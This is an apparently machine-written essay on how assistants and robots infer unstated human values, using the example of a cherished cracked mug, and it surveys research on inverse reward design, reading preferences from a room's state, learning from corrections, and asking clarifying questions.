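Suppose a keepsake turns up in one cleaning out of 20 and the assistant throws it away half the time. The owner would need to check 119 cleanings, or more than two years of weekly cleaning, to have a 95% chance of catching this. She would catch it only after losing something she wanted to keep.

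Programmers usually find out sooner that they left something unstated. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* analyses usage logs from a code editor in a large company. Developers often had to repeat or rephrase a request, which the researchers take as a sign that the developers were struggling to explain what they wanted. The researchers found five common kinds of information missing from the unsatisfactory requests. Rephrasing is a reasonable way to find out what one forgot to say when the first attempt is code that one can discard, but it works badly when the first attempt is an action that can't be undone, such as emptying the bin.

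An assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by asking. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) describes chatbots that revert to a default response when a request lacks information, and proposes a standing instruction to ask for clarification where appropriate. There is less evidence on how often current assistants ask when they should. Yang and colleagues scored only whether the answers met the requirements, so a wrong answer would get the same score whether or not the model was uncertain about a requirement.

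### Recording a task and being watched

An assistant can also learn from what a person does on a computer. Suppose the owner wants a software agent to keep her downloads folder tidy. She could teach it by recording herself clearing out the folder, or she could let it watch her use the computer as usual and infer what she likes. The folder contains "scan0004", a crooked scan of a photograph of her grandmother. She cares about it as much as she does about the mug.

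Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues built a system of the second kind, described in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). A language model turns screenshots and other traces of ordinary computer use into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with a confidence of 1.0 that the user has been invited to a wedding, and with 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. While one of the researchers was writing the paper, the system inferred with a confidence of 0.5 that he was struggling with the technical evaluation. The system revises these statements as it collects more data, and it records the evidence and reasoning behind each one.

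A recording gives an agent better grounds for assuming it is being taught than a stream of screenshots does. The owner made the recording for the agent's benefit, and showed that she had finished by stopping it herself. The agent can reasonably infer that she included the steps needed for an ordinary tidy-up, but it has much less reason to infer that she included every exception. If she deleted only old installers and duplicate invoices that day, she had no occasion to show what to do with an unlabelled scan.

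A recording also contains things that she didn't mean to teach. She might sort the files by date because the folder was already in that order, or open a spreadsheet by mistake and close it again. An agent that believes she chose every step for its benefit could copy both. This is the same problem as in the blue cloth example, and it is more of a risk with a recording than with passive observation, where the agent has less reason to think that any one action was a lesson.

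Passive observation gives the agent more chances to see what the owner values. Over several months, it might see her open the scan on her grandmother's birthday, which she had no reason to do in a recording about tidying. But nobody selected those months of screenshots to inform the agent, so weak sampling is the safer assumption. If she never opens the scan in that time, the agent should stay about as unsure as before whether she values it.

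An assistant can also infer too much. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps searching for hiking trails in Colorado and visiting outdoor equipment shops. Their system might conclude with high confidence that this person enjoys the outdoors. That is probably right, but he could be planning a holiday for his sister.

The researchers tested the system by building models of 18 people from their recent emails, then asking those people to judge the statements it produced. On average, they rated the statements as 76% accurate, and they rated all of the highest-confidence statements as accurate. In a second test, five people let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days. They found a meaningful number of its suggestions useful, and two asked to keep it.

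These results are encouraging about one of the two errors, inferring a value that the person doesn't hold. They provide little evidence about missed values, because participants judged only the statements the system made. The system could make a hundred true statements about the owner, never mention the scan, and still be 100% accurate. To measure what it missed, researchers would need to ask people what matters to them and check whether the system had found it. They should probably also show people a list and ask which items they recognise as mattering to them, as in the study of business students.

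Well-calibrated confidence would help the agent decide when to ask. With the penalties used for the mug, a confidence of 0.4 that she wanted to keep the scan would justify asking before deleting it. If the system had never formed a statement about the scan, the agent would have no confidence value on which to base that decision.

### Three explanations for a missed wish

Suppose the owner shows a language-model assistant how she wipes the counters and tells it to clear out the kitchen, and it throws away the cracked mug. The assistant may have inferred from her lesson that she didn't care about the mug. It may never have considered that anyone could care about a cracked mug. Or it may have noticed that the mug could be a keepsake and followed her literal request anyway. Only the first failure involves the teaching assumption, and correcting one of these failures may not correct the others.

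Researchers could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the assistant asks about the mug more often.

| Change to the situation | If it inferred that she didn't care | If it never considered the mug | If it noticed but followed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone interrupts her lesson | Asks more | Little change | Little change |
| Someone mentions that people keep broken crockery as keepsakes | Little change | Asks more | Little change |
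| She says that her wishes matter more than her exact words | Little change | Little change | Asks more |

In practice, the results would be harder to interpret than the predictions suggest. An interruption could make the assistant consider what it hasn't seen, and so consider the mug for the first time. Researchers could check this by having the phone ring in every version, but in some only after she has finished. Any of the changes might also just make the assistant more hesitant, so the kitchen should contain some obvious rubbish too, such as potato peelings. If the assistant starts asking about those as well, it has become more hesitant in general and hasn't learned anything about the mug.

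Asking the assistant whether the owner might want to keep the mug already suggests that possibility. If the assistant says yes, we learn that it can recognise a keepsake when someone suggests one, but not whether it did so while holding the mug over the bin.

Padmanabhan and colleagues come closest to identifying a hypothesis that a model had left out. GPT-4o had learned the properties of the numbers but mostly used them only when the prompt listed them. This matches the pattern in the second row of the table, except that the model responded by excluding more possibilities and could not ask questions. Wu and colleagues' circle-counting game covers part of the first row because it varies whether someone meant to inform the model, but it would need a version in which the adviser could leave something out.

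A second experiment by Harootonian and colleagues bears indirectly on the third explanation. Models marked three links that the learner probably didn't know before choosing which link to teach. This exercise had improved people's teaching. The models marked sensible links, but their teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. So a model can identify what someone is missing without making a better choice as a result. An assistant might similarly note that a mug could be a keepsake and then throw it away. The evidence is only indirect because the models in this experiment weren't following a literal request at the expense of someone's wishes.

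Models were 22.6% less likely on average to meet a requirement when Yang and colleagues left it out of the prompt, but any of the three explanations may account for this. Every prompt in the comparison stated ten other requirements. If models treat a list as complete, they should meet an unstated requirement less often when the prompt states ten others than when it states none. A test of this would also have to rule out overload, because Yang and colleagues found that models follow even stated requirements less well as the list grows. A list of the same length about something irrelevant would be a suitable control.

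The system built by Shaikh and colleagues writes down its inferences about the user before an agent acts. If an agent using it deleted the scan, someone could check the record. A record with no statement about the scan would suggest that the system had never considered it. This wouldn't be proof, because the language model could have considered the scan without writing that down, but it would be better evidence than the empty folder. A statement that she didn't need the scan would come with the system's reasoning, which might be that she hadn't included it in a lesson. And if the record gave a 60% chance that she wanted to keep the scan, the agent had that estimate and deleted the scan anyway.

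## Corrections and how well they work

The owner may have left the mug out of her lesson because she thought its status was obvious, because nothing she did that morning involved it, or because she didn't think of it. A designer who wants the assistant to keep the mug can correct for her silence in at least five ways. Each correction helps when some of these reasons apply but does little for the others, and most make the teaching assumption less useful.

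### Allowing for a forgetful teacher

The cheapest correction changes one number in the kitchen calculation. In the original version, an owner who treasured the mug always had it in mind, and showed surfaces alone only 1/5 of the time. Suppose that on half of all mornings the mug doesn't come to mind. On those mornings she is certain to show surfaces alone, so her overall chance of doing so is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.6

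An owner who cares only about surfaces still shows them alone every time. When the assistant sees only surfaces, its belief that she values the mug becomes

(0.6 × 1/2) ÷ (0.6 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 3/8

Throwing the mug away now has an expected penalty of 3.75, while asking still has a penalty of 2, so the assistant asks. When it assumed the teacher never forgot, its belief was 1/6 and it threw the mug away.

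Further rounds of reasoning no longer remove the doubt, because the owner can take account of what the assistant will conclude only on mornings when she remembers the mug. The assistant's belief therefore levels off above zero.

| Chance that the mug doesn't come to mind | Belief after one round | Belief in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

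With these penalties, the assistant asks whenever its belief is above 0.2. After one round, it asks if she forgets the mug more than one time in sixteen. In the limit, it asks only if she forgets it more than about 18% of the time. Real forgetting may well be that common. Among the business students, the rate was 10% for the most important objective and more than half for objectives in general, and the rate for a treasured mug is probably in between.

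This correction depends on the rate of forgetting, which the assistant can't learn by watching her because forgetting looks just like not caring. Someone has to supply the rate from another source. The correction also doesn't help an assistant that has no hypothesis about the mug.

There is also some discouraging evidence from Milli and Dragan, who gave their pedagogic robot a more realistic model of a teacher and found that its guesses about the reward function got no better. But their robots had to name the single most probable reward function and couldn't ask questions. By that measure, allowing for forgetting wouldn't help in the kitchen either. It raises the probability that the mug isn't ordinary from 1/6 to 3/8, so the best guess is still that the mug is ordinary. The benefit comes entirely from the assistant being unsure enough to ask. The tile experiment didn't test that, so it gives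 no reason to expect the correction to fail. But real teachers also depart from the models in ways other than forgetting, so an assistant that is suitably unsure about the mug could still be wrongly certain about the blue cloth.

Milli and Dragan mention another possible repair, which is to choose a model of people by how well it recovers their values instead of how well it predicts their behaviour. They warn that this is much harder to compute, because every adjustment to the model changes the sum over hypotheses in Bayes' rule. It also requires people whose values are already known.

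### Limiting a goal to the situation its author had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to cross open ground to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. She doesn't mention lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava and follows her function literally, it may drive straight in.

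Their correction treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and only for the place she wrote it for. The chance that she writes a particular function, given what she truly wants, is proportional to

exp(β × U)

Here U is how well the robot would do in the training environment, judged by what she truly wants, if it followed the function she wrote, and β is how skilled she is at writing such functions. The training environment has no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there whether her function punished, ignored or rewarded lava. Her function therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before. The robot does learn about grass from it, because the training environment had grass and she had to deal with it.

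This approach keeps something like the teaching assumption but limits where it applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to how listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. Alice's robot reasons like those listeners about the ground she tested it on, but infers nothing from her silence about anything else.

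A robot that maximises its average expected reward acts as if its average guess were true, so it can still enter lava when it is unsure about it. The researchers therefore made the robot cautious by having it sample reward functions consistent with Alice's and choose the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest. In their tests, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took Alice's function literally. It kept this advantage when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some of the lava then looked like the target.

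The owner of the kitchen might tell the assistant to value clean surfaces. If she has a morning of wiping in mind, following the instruction means leaving the mug alone whether or not she treasures it. The instruction therefore gives no evidence about the mug, so the assistant's belief that she treasures it stays at 1/2, and it asks. If she instead has a morning of clearing out the shelves in mind, following the instruction means throwing the mug away, and an owner who cared would probably have mentioned it. If she could give the instruction with or without that mention, a β of 0.2 lowers the assistant's belief to 0.19, which is just too low for it to ask. If she had simply forgotten what was on the top shelf, the assistant makes the old mistake again. This correction therefore protects whatever lies outside the situation she was thinking of, and the assistant has to know where that situation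 ended.

Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. A cautious assistant might never throw away anything it hadn't seen before, including the packaging from yesterday's shopping. The method also fails if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the true one. For example, if the robot described ground only by its levels of red, green and blue, there might be no weighting of the three that captured what Alice wanted.

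Giving a designer more situations to think about can reduce what she leaves out. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the method treats them all as observations of the same underlying wishes. This made the designer's job easier and improved the results. Likewise, an owner who wrote one note about wiping and another about clearing shelves would have a second chance to think of the mug.

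### Reading values from the state of a room

The kitchen contains evidence that nobody staged. The robot of Shah and colleagues spared the vase in Alice's path because it was still intact after she had been walking about. To reach that conclusion, the robot considers each reward function Alice might have, imagines every history that could have led to the room as it stands, and adds up their probabilities:

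P(room | reward function) = Σ P(history | reward function)

If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely histories would end with a broken one. An intact vase is therefore evidence that her reward function penalises breakage.

The same reasoning applies to the mug, which has stood on its shelf for twenty years. Suppose an owner who treasured a cracked mug would certainly keep it, while one who didn't care about it would have a 10% chance of throwing it out each year. The indifferent owner would then have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of still having it after twenty years. An assistant that started at 50% should now be 89% sure that she values the mug. If it then takes her lesson as teaching, with one round of reasoning, its belief falls only to 62%, and it asks her.

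But that depends on her clearing the shelf regularly. If she looks up there so seldom that the yearly chance is 1%, the mug's survival raises the assistant's belief only from 0.5 to 0.55. The robot broke the vase that stood far from Alice's route for the same reason. Shah and colleagues found that the robot spared even that vase if it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes on which she would have met the vase.

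The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been in the room. If it overestimates that time, it becomes surer that she wants the vase intact, since she would have passed up more chances to break it. But it becomes less sure that she wants things she has only begun to do. In one simulation, Alice has put two apples in a basket. She seems to want apples if that took her a few minutes, but she can't want them much if she had all day.

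Shah and colleagues compared their robot with two simpler ones, which avoided side effects without learning anything about Alice. A robot penalized for any change spared both vases, including the one that the learning robot broke. But in a room with a moving toy train, it broke the train at once to stop it changing position. A robot penalized for closing off future possibilities left the train alone and also spared both vases. But it would not use up a battery to keep the train running, as Alice had been doing, because nobody could replace the battery. In a kitchen, such a robot would protect both the mug and the potato peelings.

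These rooms were tiny, and the researchers told the robot how each one worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced those instructions with models that learn to run a simulation backwards from a snapshot. Given ten snapshots of a simulated cheetah running forwards, the system learned to run and scored 6,917 points, compared with 13,236 for a system trained on the true reward. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well. A much cruder method that only tried to keep the world looking like the snapshots did better at making the cheetah run backwards. But at balancing a pendulum, it scored 3 points out of 1,000, compared with 335 for the full system.

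Lindner and colleagues also describe two ways a robot can misread a room. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, and a robot that took the mess as his preference would keep it that way. Most rooms also reflect the choices of several people. The mug may be on the high shelf because the owner's husband wanted it in the bin and she wanted it on the table. Their system assumes that one person arranged everything, so it would explain this compromise with a single set of wishes that might belong to neither of them.

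### Noticing that no known value explains a correction

Suppose the owner sees the mug in the assistant's hand and grabs its arm. An assistant that knows only about counters and tables will try to explain the grab in terms of those, and may conclude that it was standing too close to the table.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup. In one example, the robot knows that people may care how high it holds the cup above the table, but not that they may care how close it comes to them. A woman pushes the arm sideways to keep it away from her body. The push also lowers the cup slightly, so the robot learns to carry cups lower, which she never wanted.

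Their method asks how efficiently the person pushed. If she had wanted only to lower the cup, she could have pushed straight down and used less force. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on everything it knows about, and compares it with the real one:

β = k ÷ (2 × (actual effort − least effort))

Here each effort is the square of the force she used or could have used, and k is the number of directions in which she could push. For example, if k is 7 and the actual effort is 10, β is 7 when the least effort is 9.5, but only 0.5 when the least effort is 3. A high β suggests that she was correcting something the robot knows about, and a low one suggests that she had something else in mind. The robot learns less from a correction the less likely it is that the correction concerned something it knows about.

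The researchers first recorded 12 people pushing the arm, and β was reliably higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. They then had 12 people correct a robot as it learned. When the model lacked the relevant feature, the robot with the new method ended up reliably closer to the behaviour the person wanted than one that learned from every push. The two did equally well when the model included the feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to whole demonstrations, which could help with the careful two-handed lift. Because that lift is an inefficient way to clear a shelf, an assistant with this method should at least detect signs that it has missed something.

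The robot still lacks the missing feature, so in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had it ask the person to teach it that feature. To teach it to keep away from a laptop, the person holds the arm over the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. Each point on this path should have more of the feature than any later point, so a path of 39 points gives the robot 741 comparisons to learn from. In a test, 12 people new to the method taught a simulated robot using ten such paths per feature. The features it learned were much closer to the true ones than random features were. The participants' results weren't significantly worse than the researchers' own, but nearly all the participants were men and all had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them which feature to teach, so the test doesn't show whether people can teach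 something they care about but haven't put into words. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show with a robot arm.

Moving the arm can also leave it unclear which object mattered. If a cup stands next to the laptop, a path that leads away from one leads away from both. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the person move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until she finds the motion acceptable, so only the object she moved can explain the change. In the scene with the cup and the laptop, none of their models learned from arm movements that the laptop was what mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others marked out far too much. The researchers made all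 the corrections themselves, so whether other people would find this method natural is untested. An owner might do something similar anyway, by taking the mug out of a box of rubbish and putting it back on the shelf.

All of these methods start from a correction, so they depend on the owner seeing the mistake in time. She can stop a robot arm that moves too close to her because it is in front of her. If she is at work when the assistant empties the bin, the assistant gets no correction to learn from until the mug is gone.

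### Asking

The assistant can decide whether to ask about the mug because the example gives the penalties. For most requests, nobody can put numbers on the penalties. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a language model to predict which questions would be most useful.

They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The model then questioned a simulated user, another language model that had the full description and was instructed to answer only what it was asked. The more hidden details the model recovered, the higher its reward. On 78 new pictures, with one question allowed for each hidden detail, the model recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after it. With no questions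 allowed, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

This approach scores a conversation by counting hidden details, which lets the training reward a whole series of questions. Pranav and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who simulated users with different readings of the same ambiguous question and trained a model to prefer the single follow-up that best revealed each user's reading.

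The questions place a burden on the user. In the simulations, the trained model's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. With simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, the trained model recovered 69.1% of the details. When the researchers let it decide when to stop, it tended to stop too soon. In 456 sessions with 76 real people, however, the trained model helped them match a picture more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

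Assistants without such training seem to ask too little or to ask the wrong things. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a study of how questions can bring out the preferences behind vague descriptions, says that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice". In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests from simulated users, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wanted a toy digger. After the conversation, each model had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models were right 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computing tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking after one or two turns. The researchers ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and newer models have come out since.

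Dai and colleagues also put people in the assistant's place, with more concrete requests for five products. People found the right product in 48% of sessions, compared with about 25% for the median model and 36.9% for the best one. With only 50 human sessions, the lead over the best model could be due to chance. But when the models read the conversations from the human sessions, their median score rose to 49.5%, so they could identify the right product about as often as people had once somebody else had asked the right questions.

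Training also raised a small model's score on the vague shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%. That drop may matter more for the mug, because an assistant with low confidence can leave the mug where it is.

None of these tests included a person who had forgotten what she wanted. The simulated users could consult a complete description, the people in the picture study could look at the picture, and those who played the user in the shopping study were describing things they had already bought. The results show that good questions can recover what people know and haven't said, but not that questions can recover a value the person hasn't thought of.

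An open question may even make things worse. Suppose the assistant asks the owner whether there is anything she wants to keep, and she says no. If such a question brings the mug to mind only half the time, her answer should lower the assistant's probability that she wants to keep it only from 1/2 to 1/3, and the assistant should then ask about the mug by name. An assistant that assumes her "no" covers everything will throw the mug away with more confidence than if it had never asked.

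Showing her the mug itself is safer, and the assistant could put everything it is unsure about in a box for her to look through once. This also makes it reasonable to check objects that wouldn't each justify a question. Suppose the box holds twenty objects, and each has a 2% chance of being a keepsake that would bring a penalty of 10 if lost. Throwing away any one of them has an expected penalty of only 0.2, but throwing away all twenty has an expected penalty of 4. If looking through the box is no more trouble than answering one question, the assistant should show it to her. The assistant doesn't even need to imagine why somebody would keep a cracked mug, as long as it puts the mug in the box instead of the bin.

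### Which correction suits which reason

The table compares the five corrections by why the owner left the mug out.

| Correction | She thought it was obvious | No occasion arose | She didn't think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for forgetting | Only if the rate allows for this too | Only if the rate allows for this too | Keeps the assistant in doubt |
| Limit the goal to its situation | Helps only if the mug played no part in that situation | Keeps the assistant in doubt | Helps only if the mug played no part in that situation |
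| Read the state of the room | Works if she has acted on the value before | Fails if she never had occasion to act on it | Works if she has acted on the value before |
| Notice unexplained corrections | Works if she sees the mistake in time | Works if she sees the mistake in time | Works if the sight of the mistake reminds her |
| Ask | Works | Works | Works if the question puts the mug in front of her |

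The first two corrections can only keep the assistant from becoming too sure. They are of little use unless the assistant can act on its doubt, usually by asking the owner. Only by examining the state of the room can the assistant learn about a forgotten value without involving her, since she may have looked after the mug for years without thinking about it. This fails if she never had occasion to act on the value, but then she can easily answer a question about it. The two methods therefore work well together, because the assistant can use the state of the room to choose what to put in the box and then let her decide what to take out.

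An assistant could also drop the teaching assumption altogether and read everything the owner does literally. The most obvious drawback is that it would need more examples from an owner who really was teaching, just as learners without a teacher needed more in the rectangle task.

A literal assistant also asks more questions than a pedagogic one. Suppose there are twenty objects in the kitchen that the assistant is unsure about, and the owner, who really is teaching, points out the three she wants to keep. A pedagogic assistant asks nothing further. A literal one asks about each of the other seventeen, at a penalty of 2 per question, or 34 in total. Throwing away a treasured object she forgot to point out carries a penalty of 10, so the separate questions are worthwhile only if she forgot at least four. If the assistant showed her all seventeen in a box instead, one forgotten keepsake would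 more than justify the interruption.

The remaining option is to watch her more closely, which also has drawbacks. An assistant that infers values from the state of a house has to look on the shelves and in the drawers, where it may find medicines and unpaid bills as well as mugs. The system that learned about people from their screens needed the same kind of access to their computers. Some owners would rather answer twenty questions than allow this. An assistant could limit the intrusion by examining only the things it is about to throw away, but it would then know less about how she treats everything else.

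Milli and Dragan suggest helping the teacher instead. People may find it easier to teach a robot if they can predict what it will conclude, and a simple literal robot may be easier to predict than one that reasons about their intentions. The assistant could also tell the owner how it will interpret her silence. If it says beforehand that it will throw out any damaged crockery she hasn't mentioned, she has a reason to check the shelves. She could still miss the mug, but she would know that the assistant needed a complete list.
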